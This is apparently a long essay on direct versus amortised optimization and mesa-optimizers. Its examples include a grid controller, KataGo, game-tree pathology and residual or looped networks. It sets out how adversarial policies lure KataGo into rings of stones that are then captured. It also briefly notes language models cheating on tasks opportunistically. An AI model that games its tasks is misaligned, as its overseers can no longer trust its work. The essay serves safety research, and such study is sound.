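Real systems that manage without search usually acquire their answers through training. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, a 2022 essay by Beren Millidge at the AI safety company Conjecture, distinguishes two kinds of optimization. *Direct optimization* works out a good answer to each problem as it arises, as a searching chess program does before each move. *Amortised optimization* uses examples to learn a map from problems to answers, then applies that map to new problems.

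If $L(x,a)$ is the loss of answer $a$ to problem $x$, an ideal direct optimizer returns the answer with the lowest loss:

$$a^*(x) = \arg\min_a L(x,a)$$

An amortised optimizer has a function $f_\phi$ with adjustable weights $\phi$. Training chooses the weights that best reproduce the answers $y_i$ to a set of example problems $x_i$, where $\ell$ measures the error on each:

$$\phi^* = \arg\min_\phi \sum_i \ell\big(f_\phi(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

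The trained model answers a new problem $x$ by computing $f_{\phi^*}(x)$. Training also involves minimization, but over weights instead of answers, and it ends before the model receives the new problem.

Amortising computation means spreading it over many uses. Filling B's table takes 24 searches, one for each starting cell, while A performs 60 searches every time it goes through all 24 starts. After a thousand such rounds, A has performed 60,000 searches and B only the original 24.

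Millidge says that most machine learning is amortised in this sense. A reader of the essay gave an example in which both methods use the same objective. Developers of language models often train a second network, a *reward model*, to score answers. They can generate many answers to a question, score them all and return the best, which is direct optimization. They can also use the scores to train the language model until its first answer tends to score well. This takes more computation beforehand but much less per question.

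Many systems combine search with learned responses. The Go program AlphaGo searches, but it uses a learned policy to suggest moves and a learned function to estimate how good a position is. Other networks play strong chess without an explicit search program. People, too, do familiar tasks by habit and plan when a task is new and matters to them. Beren's 2023 summary, "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation", therefore treats the two methods as ends of a spectrum.

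Direct and amortised optimizers differ most clearly on unfamiliar problems. A direct optimizer can improve its answer by computing for longer, and a chess program that works this way needs only the rules of chess. An amortised chess program has to train on many games, and its move in an unfamiliar position depends on how the learned function generalizes from those games.

One reader of the summary objected that a "direct optimizer" sounds almost exactly like the mesa-optimizer of Hubinger and colleagues' 2019 paper. This is nearly right for trained models, since Millidge explains mesa-optimization as the possibility that amortised training produces a network containing a direct optimizer. The distinction adds more about amortised optimizers, because Millidge also describes how models become competent without search, the drawbacks of working that way, and where such models are likely to fail.

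"Direct" is also slightly broader than "searching", because the one-step solver for quadratics works out each answer from the objective without comparing candidates. A program that stores only the finished formula, $-b/2a$, gives the same answers but only applies a map from coefficients to answers. It is hard to say whether this program still counts as direct, since a person did the optimizing once, in general form, for all quadratics.

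### How fast tables grow

B's table is small because its goal never moves and its grid has no walls. The five-by-five grid has 40 edges between neighbouring cells. If each edge may or may not have a wall, there are $2^{40}$, or about 1.1 trillion, possible layouts. A table that covers them all needs an entry for each combination of layout, goal and starting cell.

| What can change | Calculation | Entries |
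|---|---|---|
| Starting cell | 24 | 24 |
| Starting cell and goal | 25 × 24 | 600 |
| Starting cell, goal and walls | $2^{40}$ × 600 | about 660 trillion |

Each entry needs three bits to encode one of four directions or "no route", so the largest table takes up about 250 terabytes, which would fit on a shelf of hard drives. A six-by-six grid, however, has 60 internal edges and 1,260 pairs of start and goal, so the table grows to $1.5 \times 10^{21}$ entries, over two million times as many. Controller A handles the larger grid with the same program and 20 more bits to record the walls.

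A billion different training examples from the five-by-five grid would cover only one entry in 660,000. If a network trained on them finds its way through nearly all new layouts, it can't be retrieving a stored answer each time, though this doesn't show that it searches.

### Rules that replace entries

Consider a controller E that knows the positions of the marker and the goal, and follows four rules:

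1. If the goal is in a higher row, move up.
2. Otherwise, if it is in a column further right, move right.
3. Otherwise, if it is in a lower row, move down.
4. Otherwise, move left.

On a grid without walls, E makes the same moves that A works out, for all 600 combinations of goal and start. It also works unchanged on a grid of a thousand by a thousand cells, where a table would need about a trillion entries. Like a thermostat, E compares a reading with a target and acts on the difference. It never works out where a move would lead, and it has no stored answers. A system can therefore succeed without search or memorized answers, even in situations that nobody prepared it for.

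With a wall directly above the centre, E gets stuck from the same six starting cells as B, and the same change for row 2, column 3 repairs it. A general rule of stepping sideways whenever a wall blocks the way would not work for every layout. If the wall is directly to the right of the centre, a marker coming from that side steps up or down, and the four rules send it straight back. Further rules and exceptions would cover more layouts, and E could also look two or three moves ahead in difficult spots. Such controllers fall between B's table and A's search, and no particular step from one to the other marks where search begins.

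The example also shows why Hubinger expects training to favour search. A short search program covers all 660 trillion entries, while a collection of rules must grow to cover more of them. However, a short program is not necessarily easy to express in a network's weights, and a collection of rules may be good enough for the layouts that occur in training.

The same caution applies to comparing language models with tables. *Against LLM Reductionism* objects that calling them "just" massive look-up tables implies that they memorize by rote and cannot handle new kinds of data, although there is evidence that they can learn general algorithms. A more exact comparison uses *N-gram rules*, which predict the next token from what followed similar short sequences in the training data. In *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (2024), a set of such rules matched up to 79 per cent of a network's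 top predictions on a collection of simple stories. The paper presents this as a description and not an explanation, because one can find a rule that fits each prediction but the paper gives no way to tell in advance which one. B's table likewise describes A's moves perfectly without explaining them.

*The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026) claims that a language model succeeds at a task if and only if its training data contains sufficiently similar tasks. A model should therefore be much better at chess than at chess with slightly altered rules. It can still do a rare task that breaks down into common ones, such as multiplying 132 by 832 and then naming the capital of Bolivia. E handles grids of every size because they are all similar in the one respect its rules use, so the theory needs a way to determine whether tasks are sufficiently similar without relying on whether the model succeeds.

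### Training a network to imitate an optimizer

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, trained networks to copy an optimizer step by step. They used a function with a single lowest point:

$$f(x) = \tfrac12 (x-b)^{T} A\,(x-b)$$

Here $x$ is a list of four numbers, $b$ is the lowest point, and the matrix $A$ sets how steeply the function rises in each direction. The researchers chose $A$ so that the function curves 50 times as sharply in one direction as in another, like a long, narrow valley. A hand-written program then used *steepest descent*, taking steps of length 0.005 in the steepest downhill direction. It ran from 20,000 random starting points for 4,096 steps each, which gave about 80 million pairs of a position and the step taken from it.

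The networks were transformers, the type used in current language models, with between 47,000 and 5 million weights. They learned to predict the step from the position, with both written as strings of digits and signs. During training, each position came from the hand-written program's path. In the test, the researchers' code added each predicted step to the position and gave the network the result as its next input, so the network followed its own path. Each network took 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points.

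Hägele and colleagues split the error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

*Bias* is how far the results are from the right answer on average, and *variance* is how widely they scatter around their own average. *Error-incoherence* is variance's share of the total error. This share can rise even as a model improves. For example, if squared bias falls from 9 to 1 and variance falls from 1 to 0.5, the total error falls from 10 to 1.5, but variance's share rises from 10 to 33 per cent.

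Larger networks reduced bias much faster than variance, so more of their remaining error came from variance. Variance's share of the error also rose during the run in networks of every size, but it levelled off at a lower value in the small networks, which at some point lost the path and stalled. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learn the correct objective faster than they learn to sustain a long, coherent series of actions.

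They describe the set-up as an attempt to train a mesa-optimizer, but a network could pass this test perfectly without being one. There is only one function and the input contains only the position, so the correct output is a fixed step for each position. A network can learn this map without representing $f$ or comparing possible steps, much as B has a fixed move for each cell. The network and the code that updates the position would together still form an optimizing system in Flint's sense, because a network that copies the steps perfectly moves the position downhill from wherever a disturbance puts it. The experiment therefore measures how well a learned policy converges on a target, not whether the network searches.

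Even the conclusion about objectives is disputed. A critic argued in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that the small networks miss the minimum because they lack ability, not because they tend to pursue something else. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, didn't understand this contrast, and replied that patterns in how errors change with size often carry over from toy systems to large ones. A commenter defended the result as some evidence that models learn the right target first, but left open how strong that evidence is. The critic seems right about this experiment. The networks were trained on only one target, so the result gives little indication of which target a network would learn if several fit its training equally well.

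Hägele and colleagues also argue that optimizers of a fixed loss are a vanishingly small fraction of possible dynamical systems, so a network won't become one without considerable effort. The critic pointed out that systems that write grammatical English are also rare in this sense, yet training produces them. Sohl-Dickstein agreed, and said the point was that developers have to work for nearly every such property. Both meant how a system behaves over time, and a network could acquire that behaviour with or without an internal search.

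### Language models as collections of shallow circuits

A proposal from early 2026 extends the idea of a table to whole language models. Its author would have predicted in 2019 that systems as capable as today's would be relentless optimizers, and wanted to explain why they don't seem to be. In this proposal, a language model is a huge collection of *circuits*, each a small computation with only a few sequential steps. Many circuits share the same neurons, so a network can hold far more circuits than its width would suggest, and one circuit can use another's output. The model selects circuits that suit the text so far, much as B looks up its cell, except that the model finds a small program instead of a finished answer.

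The author's evidence is impressionistic. Language models working on a hard problem often seem to try one strategy after another, and less often use the details of a failed attempt to devise a better one. When they cheat on a task, they seem to do so opportunistically rather than as part of a larger plan. If the proposal is right, developers might make a model safe by finding its harmful circuits and weakening them one at a time. The author guesses, very speculatively, that a model with a trillion weights contains fewer than a quadrillion circuits.

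Several readers accepted much of the description but not the conclusions. One observed that logic gates are as shallow as a circuit can be, but people build every kind of program from them. Another made a similar point about the brain, where crude mechanisms produce individual thoughts that together achieve impressive things. A third asked what it would mean for a circuit that adds two numbers to be aligned.

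The author and a reader also disagreed about how much a model can carry over from one token to the next. The author compared a model's written reasoning to a row of identical people, each of whom hears what has been said so far, thinks for a moment and adds one word. The reader replied that a model's later steps can also use the internal results of earlier steps, which hold far more information than a single word. The author conceded that long chains of written reasoning might make the whole argument moot.

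The point about logic gates is a serious problem for the plan to make models safe circuit by circuit, because harmless parts can add up to a harmful program, but it doesn't refute the description itself. A language model could consist entirely of shallow circuits and still search over many tokens, with one circuit generating an option and another evaluating it. So evidence that each part is simple doesn't show whether the whole system searches.

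### Whether the search happened earlier

Block credits the machine's intelligence to its programmers, and Millidge writes that all of an amortised agent's optimization happened during training. One might conclude that success requires search, and that B's search happened earlier. Some researchers therefore say that a very large table that behaves like an agent must have an optimizer somewhere in its history.

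This is usually a convincing explanation of why a table works. If somebody filled B's 24 entries at random, the chance of getting a shortest route from every cell would be $2^{16}/4^{24}$, or about one in 4.3 billion. A table that works is therefore good evidence that something selected its entries. But the selection need not have involved a search through routes, since a person could fill the table by applying E's four rules.

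"The search happened earlier" can also mean two different things. If A filled B's table, a search has already covered every situation that B will meet. Training, however, searches through settings of the weights, so when a trained network receives a problem unlike any of its training examples, no search has covered that problem.

A search that has already finished also differs from one still running somewhere else. Block compares the talking machine with a two-way radio that has an intelligent person at the other end. Neither device is intelligent, but the person on the radio hears each question before answering, whereas the machine's programmers finished their work before the judge typed anything. Block also describes a man called Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other. Jones contributes nothing, yet his moves respond to positions that nobody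 foresaw, because the grandmasters are still thinking. Likewise, a controller that queries A for every move will find its way around a new wall if A receives information about it, but a table copied from A last week won't.

Knowing that a search once took place helps to explain a system's past success, but not to predict how it will respond to a change. A system also isn't safe just because its search is in the past, since a table does the same harm as a harmful search wherever it contains the moves that search would have chosen.

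## Searching without reaching goals

Controller F has the same map, stored goal and search as controller A, but its wheels are connected wrongly, so the marker always moves a quarter turn clockwise from the direction F plans. When F plans a move up, for example, the marker goes right. F's program contains no record of this fault. After each move, F reads the marker's new position and searches again, as A does.

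Under F, the marker never enters the centre, whatever order F tries moves in and however large the grid is. The marker could enter only from one of the four adjacent cells. From each of these, the only shortest route is a single move straight into the centre, so F plans that move. The wheels carry out the move sideways, and the marker ends up diagonal to the centre.

From the top left corner, the marker moves down three cells and then right along row 4, passing directly below the centre. When it reaches the right-hand edge, F pushes it against that edge forever, finding a new shortest route before each push. All 19 starts in the first four rows end in this cell, and the five starts in the bottom row end in the corner below it. On average, the marker starts 2.5 moves from the centre and finishes 3.2 moves away, so it ends farther from F's stored goal than it would with no controller.

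The search-based definition counts F as an optimizer whose objective is the centre. Flint's definition also counts F and its tray as an optimizing system, but with two of the 25 cells as the target. The marker converges on those two cells, and it goes back to one of them if somebody moves it to any cell except the centre. If we unplug the wheels, F's program goes on searching but the marker stays wherever somebody puts it, so only the search-based definition still counts F as an optimizer.

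### Four ways for a search to fail

The research group Dovetail calls systems like this *unsuccessful agents*. Dovetail treats an agent as a kind of structure, which can end up in surroundings where it cannot optimize anything. The group wants formal definitions that can be used to detect the agent even there. The term "unsuccessful agent" may sound contradictory to researchers who define agents purely by behaviour.

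Dovetail's examples include an agent with no input or output, and one with many sensors but none for the things it values. Another agent is in a world too complicated for it to model. A fourth faces an environment that works out what the agent wants and does the opposite.

On the grid, we can produce four kinds of failure by changing one thing about A or its surroundings:

| Cause of failure | Change | Starts that reach the centre |
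|---|---|---|
| Wrong model | The wheels are a quarter turn off and the program doesn't allow for it | 0 of 24 |
| Too little computation | A looks only two moves ahead and stays put if it finds no goal | 12 of 24 |
| No working output | Somebody unplugs the wheels | 0 of 24 |
| Nothing the agent does matters | Walls surround the centre on all four sides | 0 of 24 |

An agent's actions can also make no difference because success is certain, as on the tray with the dip.

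### Robots that keep changing their plans

A search can also use up time the agent should spend acting. Howard (2025), in *The Irrational Machine*, describes several such failures in robots that plan routes across a grid. In *plan churn*, a robot replans at every tick of its clock while its cost estimates for a few early cells vary by about one per cent, so it keeps rewriting its first three steps for a negligible gain. In *paralysis*, it evaluates options for a long time without taking a step. Howard illustrates these failures with small invented grids, not measurements of working robots.

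Near-ties are a common cause, though a tie usually disappears once the robot has taken a step, because going back would make the other route longer. The danger is greatest when the robot plans faster than it moves. Suppose A tossed a coin to choose between two equally good moves, planned ten times a second, and needed one second to turn its wheels, restarting the turn whenever the plan changed. It would need ten identical plans in a row to finish the turn, which would take 1,023 plans on average, or about 102 seconds. A's fixed order of moves prevents this. Howard's remedies are similar. The robot commits to a plan for a short time, or switches only if the gain exceeds some margin.

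Howard also describes a robot that moves but makes no progress. It always goes to the neighbouring cell it has learned to fear least. It starts in a cell with a fear value of 0.1, whose neighbours have values of 0.3, 0.9 and 0.9, so it moves to the 0.3 cell. That cell's other neighbours both have a value of 0.4, so the robot returns to the first cell and repeats the cycle forever. With these numbers, a penalty of more than 0.3 for undoing the last move would break the loop. Like controller D, this robot barely searches, since it only compares adjacent cells. But it correctly picks the cell with the lowest fear value each time, and it loops because those values do not reflect progress towards the goal.

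### Go programs that lose to weak players

The best-documented failures of this kind are in Go, where players capture groups of stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest openly available Go program, combines search with a neural network, as AlphaGo does. Its *Monte Carlo tree search* builds a tree of possible continuations, using the network's suggested moves and estimated chances of winning to decide which branch to extend next. The number of *visits* measures how much it searches before each move.

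*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) trained an attacker by playing it against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker could query KataGo's network but not see its weights. It learned to lure KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, which the attacker then captured. The attacker was a poor Go player and lost to human amateurs, while KataGo at 4,096 visits was already much stronger than the best humans.

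KataGo's developer began adding such positions to its training in December 2022, and other researchers tried further defences. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested KataGo's later networks and two defences of their own. One was nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns to train against each other. The other replaced KataGo's *convolutional* network, which combines information from neighbouring points, with a *vision transformer*, which can relate distant points directly. The table combines results from both papers with those for the December 2023 network in *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research group FAR.AI:

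| Program under attack | Visits per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | no search | 100% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 1 million | 82% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
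| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The researchers trained new attackers against the later programs, so the table doesn't rank the defences fairly. The samples at one million and ten million visits are also small, at 50 games each. But within each network, more search clearly helped. More search was still an impractical defence for the 2022 network, because ten million visits take over an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware.

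These losses seem to come mainly from a wrong model. In a comment on *Go has been un-solved*, KataGo's developer suggested that the network judges whether a group is safe by passing counts of its free neighbouring points from stone to stone. This method would work in more than 99.9 per cent of cases but fail when the stones form a ring. The developer was over 70 per cent confident that this account was roughly right, and blamed the convolutional design and a shortage of ring positions in training. The vision transformer had the same weakness, which is evidence against blaming the convolutional design. Tseng and colleagues suspect the training method, in which a program only plays against itself.

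Too little computation also contributes to the losses. Another attacker won 81 per cent of its games against the program from the nine rounds when that program used 512 visits, but only 4 per cent when it used 4,096. A commenter on *Beyond the Board* suggested that some attacks delay the loss until it is too many moves ahead for the search to find. KataGo's developer replied that those attacks still used rings. They may both be right, because if the network rates a ring as safe, it directs the search away from the moves that would capture the ring, and the search then needs many more visits to find them.

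KataGo is still very strong in ordinary play. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it two games to one with a two-stone head start, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). He won the deciding game by avoiding fights and securing territory, not by a ring attack. A month later, 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) reports, the former champion Ke Jie said in a livestream that people could beat the best programs by deliberately playing chaotic, stupid-looking moves, even after giving the program nine extra stones. He wasn't describing a test of any particular program, but his claim fits an earlier result. A Go expert on Wang and colleagues' team learned the ring attack from the game records and beat a KataGo bot that had a nine-stone advantage.

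Whether KataGo reliably brings about wins therefore depends on which opponents we include. It reliably beats nearly all human players, but it may lose most of its games against a trained attacker. The search-based definition classifies KataGo the same way in both cases, because the program runs the same tree search against every opponent.

### When more search makes things worse

More search made KataGo harder to beat, but it does not always improve play. Dana Nau studied how search depth relates to decision quality in a 1979 dissertation, and later work described *game-tree pathology*, in which looking further ahead makes a program less likely to choose a correct move. These programs use *minimax*. They look a fixed number of moves ahead, estimate the value of each position there, and work backwards, assuming that each player will choose their best move.

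A simple model shows how this can go wrong. Suppose every position offers two moves, and a player can win from it if at least one of those moves leaves the opponent in a lost position. If wins and losses occur independently and a share $w$ of positions is won at every level, then

$$w = 1 - w^2,$$

because a position is lost only if both moves leave the opponent in a won position. This gives $w \approx 0.618$. Now suppose the program misjudges 10 per cent of the positions that it evaluates directly, whether they are won or lost.

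If it looks one move ahead, it will misjudge a lost position as soon as it misjudges either of the two that follow, and the chance of this is $1 - 0.9^2$, or 19 per cent. It becomes better at recognising won positions, misjudging only 7.1 per cent of them, but this doesn't make up for the loss. Overall, it now misjudges 11.7 per cent of positions. Looking two moves ahead raises the figure to 14.1 per cent, and looking four moves ahead raises it to 19.3 per cent.

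Real games are rarely like this, because a strong position usually leads to other strong ones and estimates tend to improve as the end approaches. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) describes 2010 work in which Nau and colleagues found the effect strongest when many moves are available in each position, nearby positions differ widely in value, and the evaluation can take only a few distinct values. They found it in some parts of chess and some versions of the board game Kalah, but it was not widespread.

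Whether searching deeper makes a program play worse can depend on its evaluation function. In *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*, first presented in 1985, Abramson (2013) ran a game-playing program with two such functions. Searching deeper made play worse when the function recognised wins only at the bottom of the tree, but not when it recognised wins at various levels.

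A second problem affects any search that relies on estimates. An option can come out on top because it is good or because the search overestimates it, and every additional candidate is another chance for a bad overestimate. Suppose the true values of the candidates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the program knows them exactly, except that one candidate in a thousand is worthless and looks as if it were worth 2. The program always takes the candidate that looks best:

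| Candidates considered | Chance of choosing a worthless one | Average true value of the choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.90 |
| 30 | 3.0% | 0.94 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | nearly 0 |

Considering more candidates improves the program's choices up to about 30. Beyond that, the choices get worse, even though their estimated value keeps rising. A satnav has the same problem if its map contains a few roads that don't exist. It will choose those roads wherever they seem to offer a shortcut, while a driver who picked routes at random would seldom come across one.

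In Go, Wang and colleagues' attacker steers the game towards positions that its opponent, KataGo, overestimates. For most of a typical losing game, KataGo puts its own chance of winning above 99 per cent, and the estimate often collapses only one move before its stones are captured. The attacker did best when its own search used 128 to 600 visits per move. More visits didn't help and may have done some harm.

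### Succeeding inside a model

All these systems arguably still optimize relative to their own models. On F's map, each planned route leads to the centre. In the terms of *Selection vs Control*, F contains a good selector, judged by its model, but is a bad controller, judged by what happens in the world. This is a fair defence of the search-based definition, which does not require success.

The reply less clearly rescues an outcome-based definition. Under the amended definition, a system optimizes for a goal when it would reliably reach that goal if its model were true. F then optimizes for the centre, because it would behave exactly like A if its wheels were connected correctly.

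The first difficulty is that applying this test requires knowing what the model is. Suppose a table stores the moves the marker actually makes under F and drives a set of properly connected wheels. On this grid, it produces the same paths as F from every start. But the table has no map that could be true or false, so the amended definition either doesn't apply to it or gives it a different goal from F's. The amended definition therefore distinguishes two systems with the same outcomes, which an outcome-based definition cannot do. The woman who pressed the button for paintings raised the same difficulty, because judging her fairly required finding out what she believed.

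The amendment also admits too many systems. Suppose a controller's map has only one cell, labelled as the goal. The map always shows the marker at the goal, so the controller does nothing, yet it would succeed every time if its model were true. Requiring the model to be roughly accurate raises another problem, because a less accurate model sometimes leads to more success. Suppose we add to F's map a wall that isn't there, between the centre and the cell above it. F now plans detours around this wall, and its faulty wheels turn some of them into the moves it needs. The marker reaches the centre from eight of the 24 starts, compared with none when the map is correct.

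A system can also fail with a true model. The version of A that looks only two moves ahead has a perfect map but still fails from half the starts. To include it, we would have to ask what it would do with both a true model and enough computation, which is even further from what it actually does.

KataGo is an even harder case. Its search follows the rules of Go correctly, so in one sense its model is already true, but its network wrongly estimates that a ring of stones is safe. We can't suppose that this estimate is true while keeping the rules of Go, because under those rules the attacker can capture the ring. We could say instead that KataGo would win if its estimates were accurate, but that describes a different network.

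The amended test works best for a system like F, which has an explicit map, a stored goal and a fault that we can state separately from both. Somebody who wants to stay out of the marker's way today can predict from F's present behaviour that it will end up at the right-hand edge. An engineer about to repair the wheels needs the test to predict that the marker will then go to the centre.

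## What a single forward pass can do

Without tree search, KataGo chooses each move with one forward pass of its network. Whether such a pass can optimize depends on the definition. Yudkowsky's measure is the easiest to meet because it depends only on the result. If a network picks the right label for a photograph from 1,000 options, it scores $\log_2 1000$, or about 10 bits, no matter how it chose the label.

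Flint's definition also requires the system to recover from interference, and Flint excludes the network that identifies faces. That network is *feed-forward*, meaning that data passes from input to output without loops. Flint doesn't argue for this exclusion, but it seems natural, because a pass looks like a single calculation rather than a process that tends towards a target. However, the way the layers of most modern networks work makes the exclusion less obvious.

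### Layers that correct an estimate

In these networks, including language models, a layer does not replace what it receives. It computes a correction and adds it:

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + f_l(x_l)$$

Here $x_l$ is the network's state after layer $l$, a long list of numbers, and $f_l$ is the correction that the next layer computes from it. Engineers call this addition a *residual connection* and the running total the *residual stream*. The formula has the same form as Euler's method, which tracks a quantity over time by adding one small change after another. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) traces the idea of treating the network's depth as time to work from 2018 and 2019. If we treat layers as moments in time, we can ask whether the state recovers when somebody changes it partway through.

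Suppose the state is a single number, the right answer is 20, and each layer closes half of the remaining gap, so that $f_l(x) = \tfrac12(20 - x)$. Starting from 4, four layers move the state to 12, 16, 18 and then 19, reducing the error from 16 to 1. The table shows the effect of lowering the state by 16 partway through.

| When the disturbance happens | Error just after it | Final error |
|---|---|---|
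| Never | – | 1 |
| Before layer 1 | 32 | 2 |
| After layer 1 | 24 | 3 |
| After layer 2 | 20 | 5 |
| After layer 3 | 18 | 9 |
| After layer 4 | 17 | 17 |

With $L$ layers, a disturbance of size $d$ after layer $l$ adds $d/2^{L-l}$ to the final error. Later layers mostly correct an early disturbance, but no layers remain to correct one after the last layer. The network is also robust to damage, since removing any one layer only raises the final error from 1 to 2.

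Every layer in the example has the number 20 built in, but a useful network must give different answers to different inputs. In an ordinary network, the input enters only once, as the starting state. If the layers erased every change to that state, they would also erase the differences between inputs, so an ordinary network can correct only some disturbances.

### Refinement in image networks

Researchers first studied this kind of correction in residual networks for images, or *ResNets*. In *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016) drew on experiments in which Veit and colleagues removed single layers from trained networks. A 15-layer network without residual connections, trained to sort small photographs into ten classes, got about 90 per cent of them wrong after losing any layer, which is no better than guessing. ResNets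 usually lost only a little accuracy, though they lost more when the missing layer was early or changed the size of the state. When Veit and colleagues shuffled layers in a 110-layer ResNet, its error rose gradually with the amount of shuffling.

Greff and colleagues explained this by proposing that a whole group of layers refines one estimate, instead of each layer building new features from the previous layer's. To test the idea, they ran 5,000 images through a 50-layer ResNet and compared the intermediate states with the values the features were approaching. The average error was close to zero in three of the network's four groups of layers, and the spread of the errors shrank through every group. The shrinking is weak evidence by itself, because a random walk also gets closer to its endpoint as fewer steps remain.

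Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, asked whether the corrections also reduce the loss. If a correction is small, it changes the loss $\mathcal{L}$ by roughly

$$f_l(x_l) \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_l},$$

which is negative when the correction points downhill. Training that reduces the final loss therefore encourages every layer to move the state downhill. The researchers measured the direction in four ResNets and found that it was downhill on average throughout, most clearly in the later layers. But it was far from the steepest way down. At the end of the 110-layer network, the correction made an angle of about 96 degrees with the uphill direction, where 90 degrees would be level and 180 straight down.

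They also applied the network's final classifier to intermediate states. The accuracy of these early readouts rose gradually from layer to layer, as one would expect if the layers were refining an answer. Then they ran the last block of layers 20 more times than in training. The state grew out of control until they scaled down the block's output. With scaling, accuracy on borderline test images rose from 43 to 53 per cent, but there were only about 51 such images, so the network classified only about five more correctly. The loss on the full set of test images got worse.

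### Refinement and recovery in language models

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, found a similar division of labour in Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight language model. When they applied the model's final readout to intermediate states, the resulting next-token predictions began to approach the final one about halfway through the layers. They also skipped one layer at a time on ten maths problems. Skipping a layer in the second half hardly changed what later layers added and had almost no effect on the processing of later tokens, but it did affect the current prediction. The second half thus seems mainly to refine a prediction, while layers in the first half build on one another's results.

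Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, disturbed the state directly. They projected the states of the smaller Llama 3.1 8B onto a two-dimensional map, replaced the state at a chosen layer with a point from a grid on this map, and followed its path through later layers. The path returned close to its usual course after replacements at layers 7, 15 and 23. It often ended up far away after a replacement at layer 0, and even further after one at layer 31, the last. The halving example predicts the failure at layer 31, because no layers remain to correct the change. It doesn't predict the failure at layer 0, but the state there is the input itself, so replacing it gives the model a different problem to solve.

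This test used a single prompt and mapped the model's 4,096-dimensional state onto two dimensions. The state's return to its usual path on that map therefore doesn't show that the model would still predict the same token.

*Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the gap with an experiment on a version of the same model. The researchers added a direction associated with a concept, such as origami, to the model's states while it processed a sentence. The state's component in that direction faded over the following layers. Yet when asked which of ten sentences contained the disturbance, the model was right up to 88 per cent of the time if the researchers had disturbed an early layer, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. Information about the disturbance still reached the output, so the later layers had not simply removed it.

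*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) also reports only partial repair. When its experiments disturbed a layer about an eighth of the way through the network, later layers partly offset the changes in a few directions closely tied to the prediction.

### Models that repeat their layers

A *looped* or *recurrent-depth* model runs the same block of layers several times within one forward pass. Many looped models also feed in the original input at each repetition, which engineers call *input injection*. The state can then forget where it started without losing the question. In one dimension, with input $e$, the update might be

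$$x_{t+1} = a x_t + b e.$$

If $a$ lies between −1 and 1, the state approaches $be/(1-a)$ from any starting value, and each repetition multiplies a disturbance by $a$. With $a = b = \tfrac12$, each repetition halves the disturbance, as in the earlier example, but the state now approaches the input $e$. Without injection, $b$ is zero, and the state shrinks to zero regardless of the input.

*Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for language models. If each repetition brings any two possible states closer together by at least some fixed factor, and the model's representation of the earlier text converges, then wherever the current token's state starts, it approaches the same *fixed point*, a state that another repetition leaves unchanged.

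Trained models often behave this way, but not always. *Huginn*, a looped model with 3.5 billion weights, starts each computation from a random state. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025) shows example paths from several random starts, and the same behaviour emerges each time. For many tokens the state settles at a fixed point, but for others it orbits or drifts steadily in one direction.

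In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) ran four looped models on 256 maths problems and measured how far each state was from the one the model reached after 128 repetitions. Three models, including Huginn, settled quickly, while the fourth, Ouro, kept drifting. In a looped model that other researchers had made from Llama, the linear part of the update eventually shrinks a disturbance to about 0.48 of its size with each repetition, close to the half in the example.

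Logan (2026), in *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers*, trained a small model with a random number of repetitions at each training step. The change in its predictions from one repetition to the next fell from 0.39 at the second repetition to 0.0000085 at the sixteenth, on a standard measure of difference between probability distributions. Running the model for 32 repetitions did no harm, although training had averaged eight. Logan also trained two even smaller models, one with exactly four repetitions every time and the other with a varying number. The first model's loss was 1.97 at four repetitions but 2.50 at sixteen, while the second's stayed at about 1.88. Repeating the same layers therefore doesn't guarantee a stable end state, which also depends on how the model was trained.

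### Flint's face recognizer again

Flint's verdict fits the 15-layer network that lost all its skill when any one layer was removed, but not a looped model with input injection, which it describes badly. For a given input, such a model can have a single fixed point as its target, a large basin of starting states that lead to it, and a tendency to return to it after a disturbance.

An ordinary residual network lies somewhere between these two. If a face recognizer has 50 residual layers and corrects some disturbances to its state, it seems fair to call it a weak optimizing system, which is what Flint calls a ball in a valley. But the pass soon ends, and nothing corrects the output after the last layer, so we would have to apply the time limit Flint suggests.

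The target also depends on the photograph. If somebody swaps the photograph before the pass begins, the network correctly produces a different name. Anyone who claims that the network "recovers" therefore has to specify that the disturbance changes its internal state but not its input.

### Converging, descending a loss and comparing candidates

A forward pass may recover perfectly without searching. The evidence could support the claim that the state converges, that it descends a loss, or that the network compares candidates. Only the last of these matches the wording of the search-based definition.

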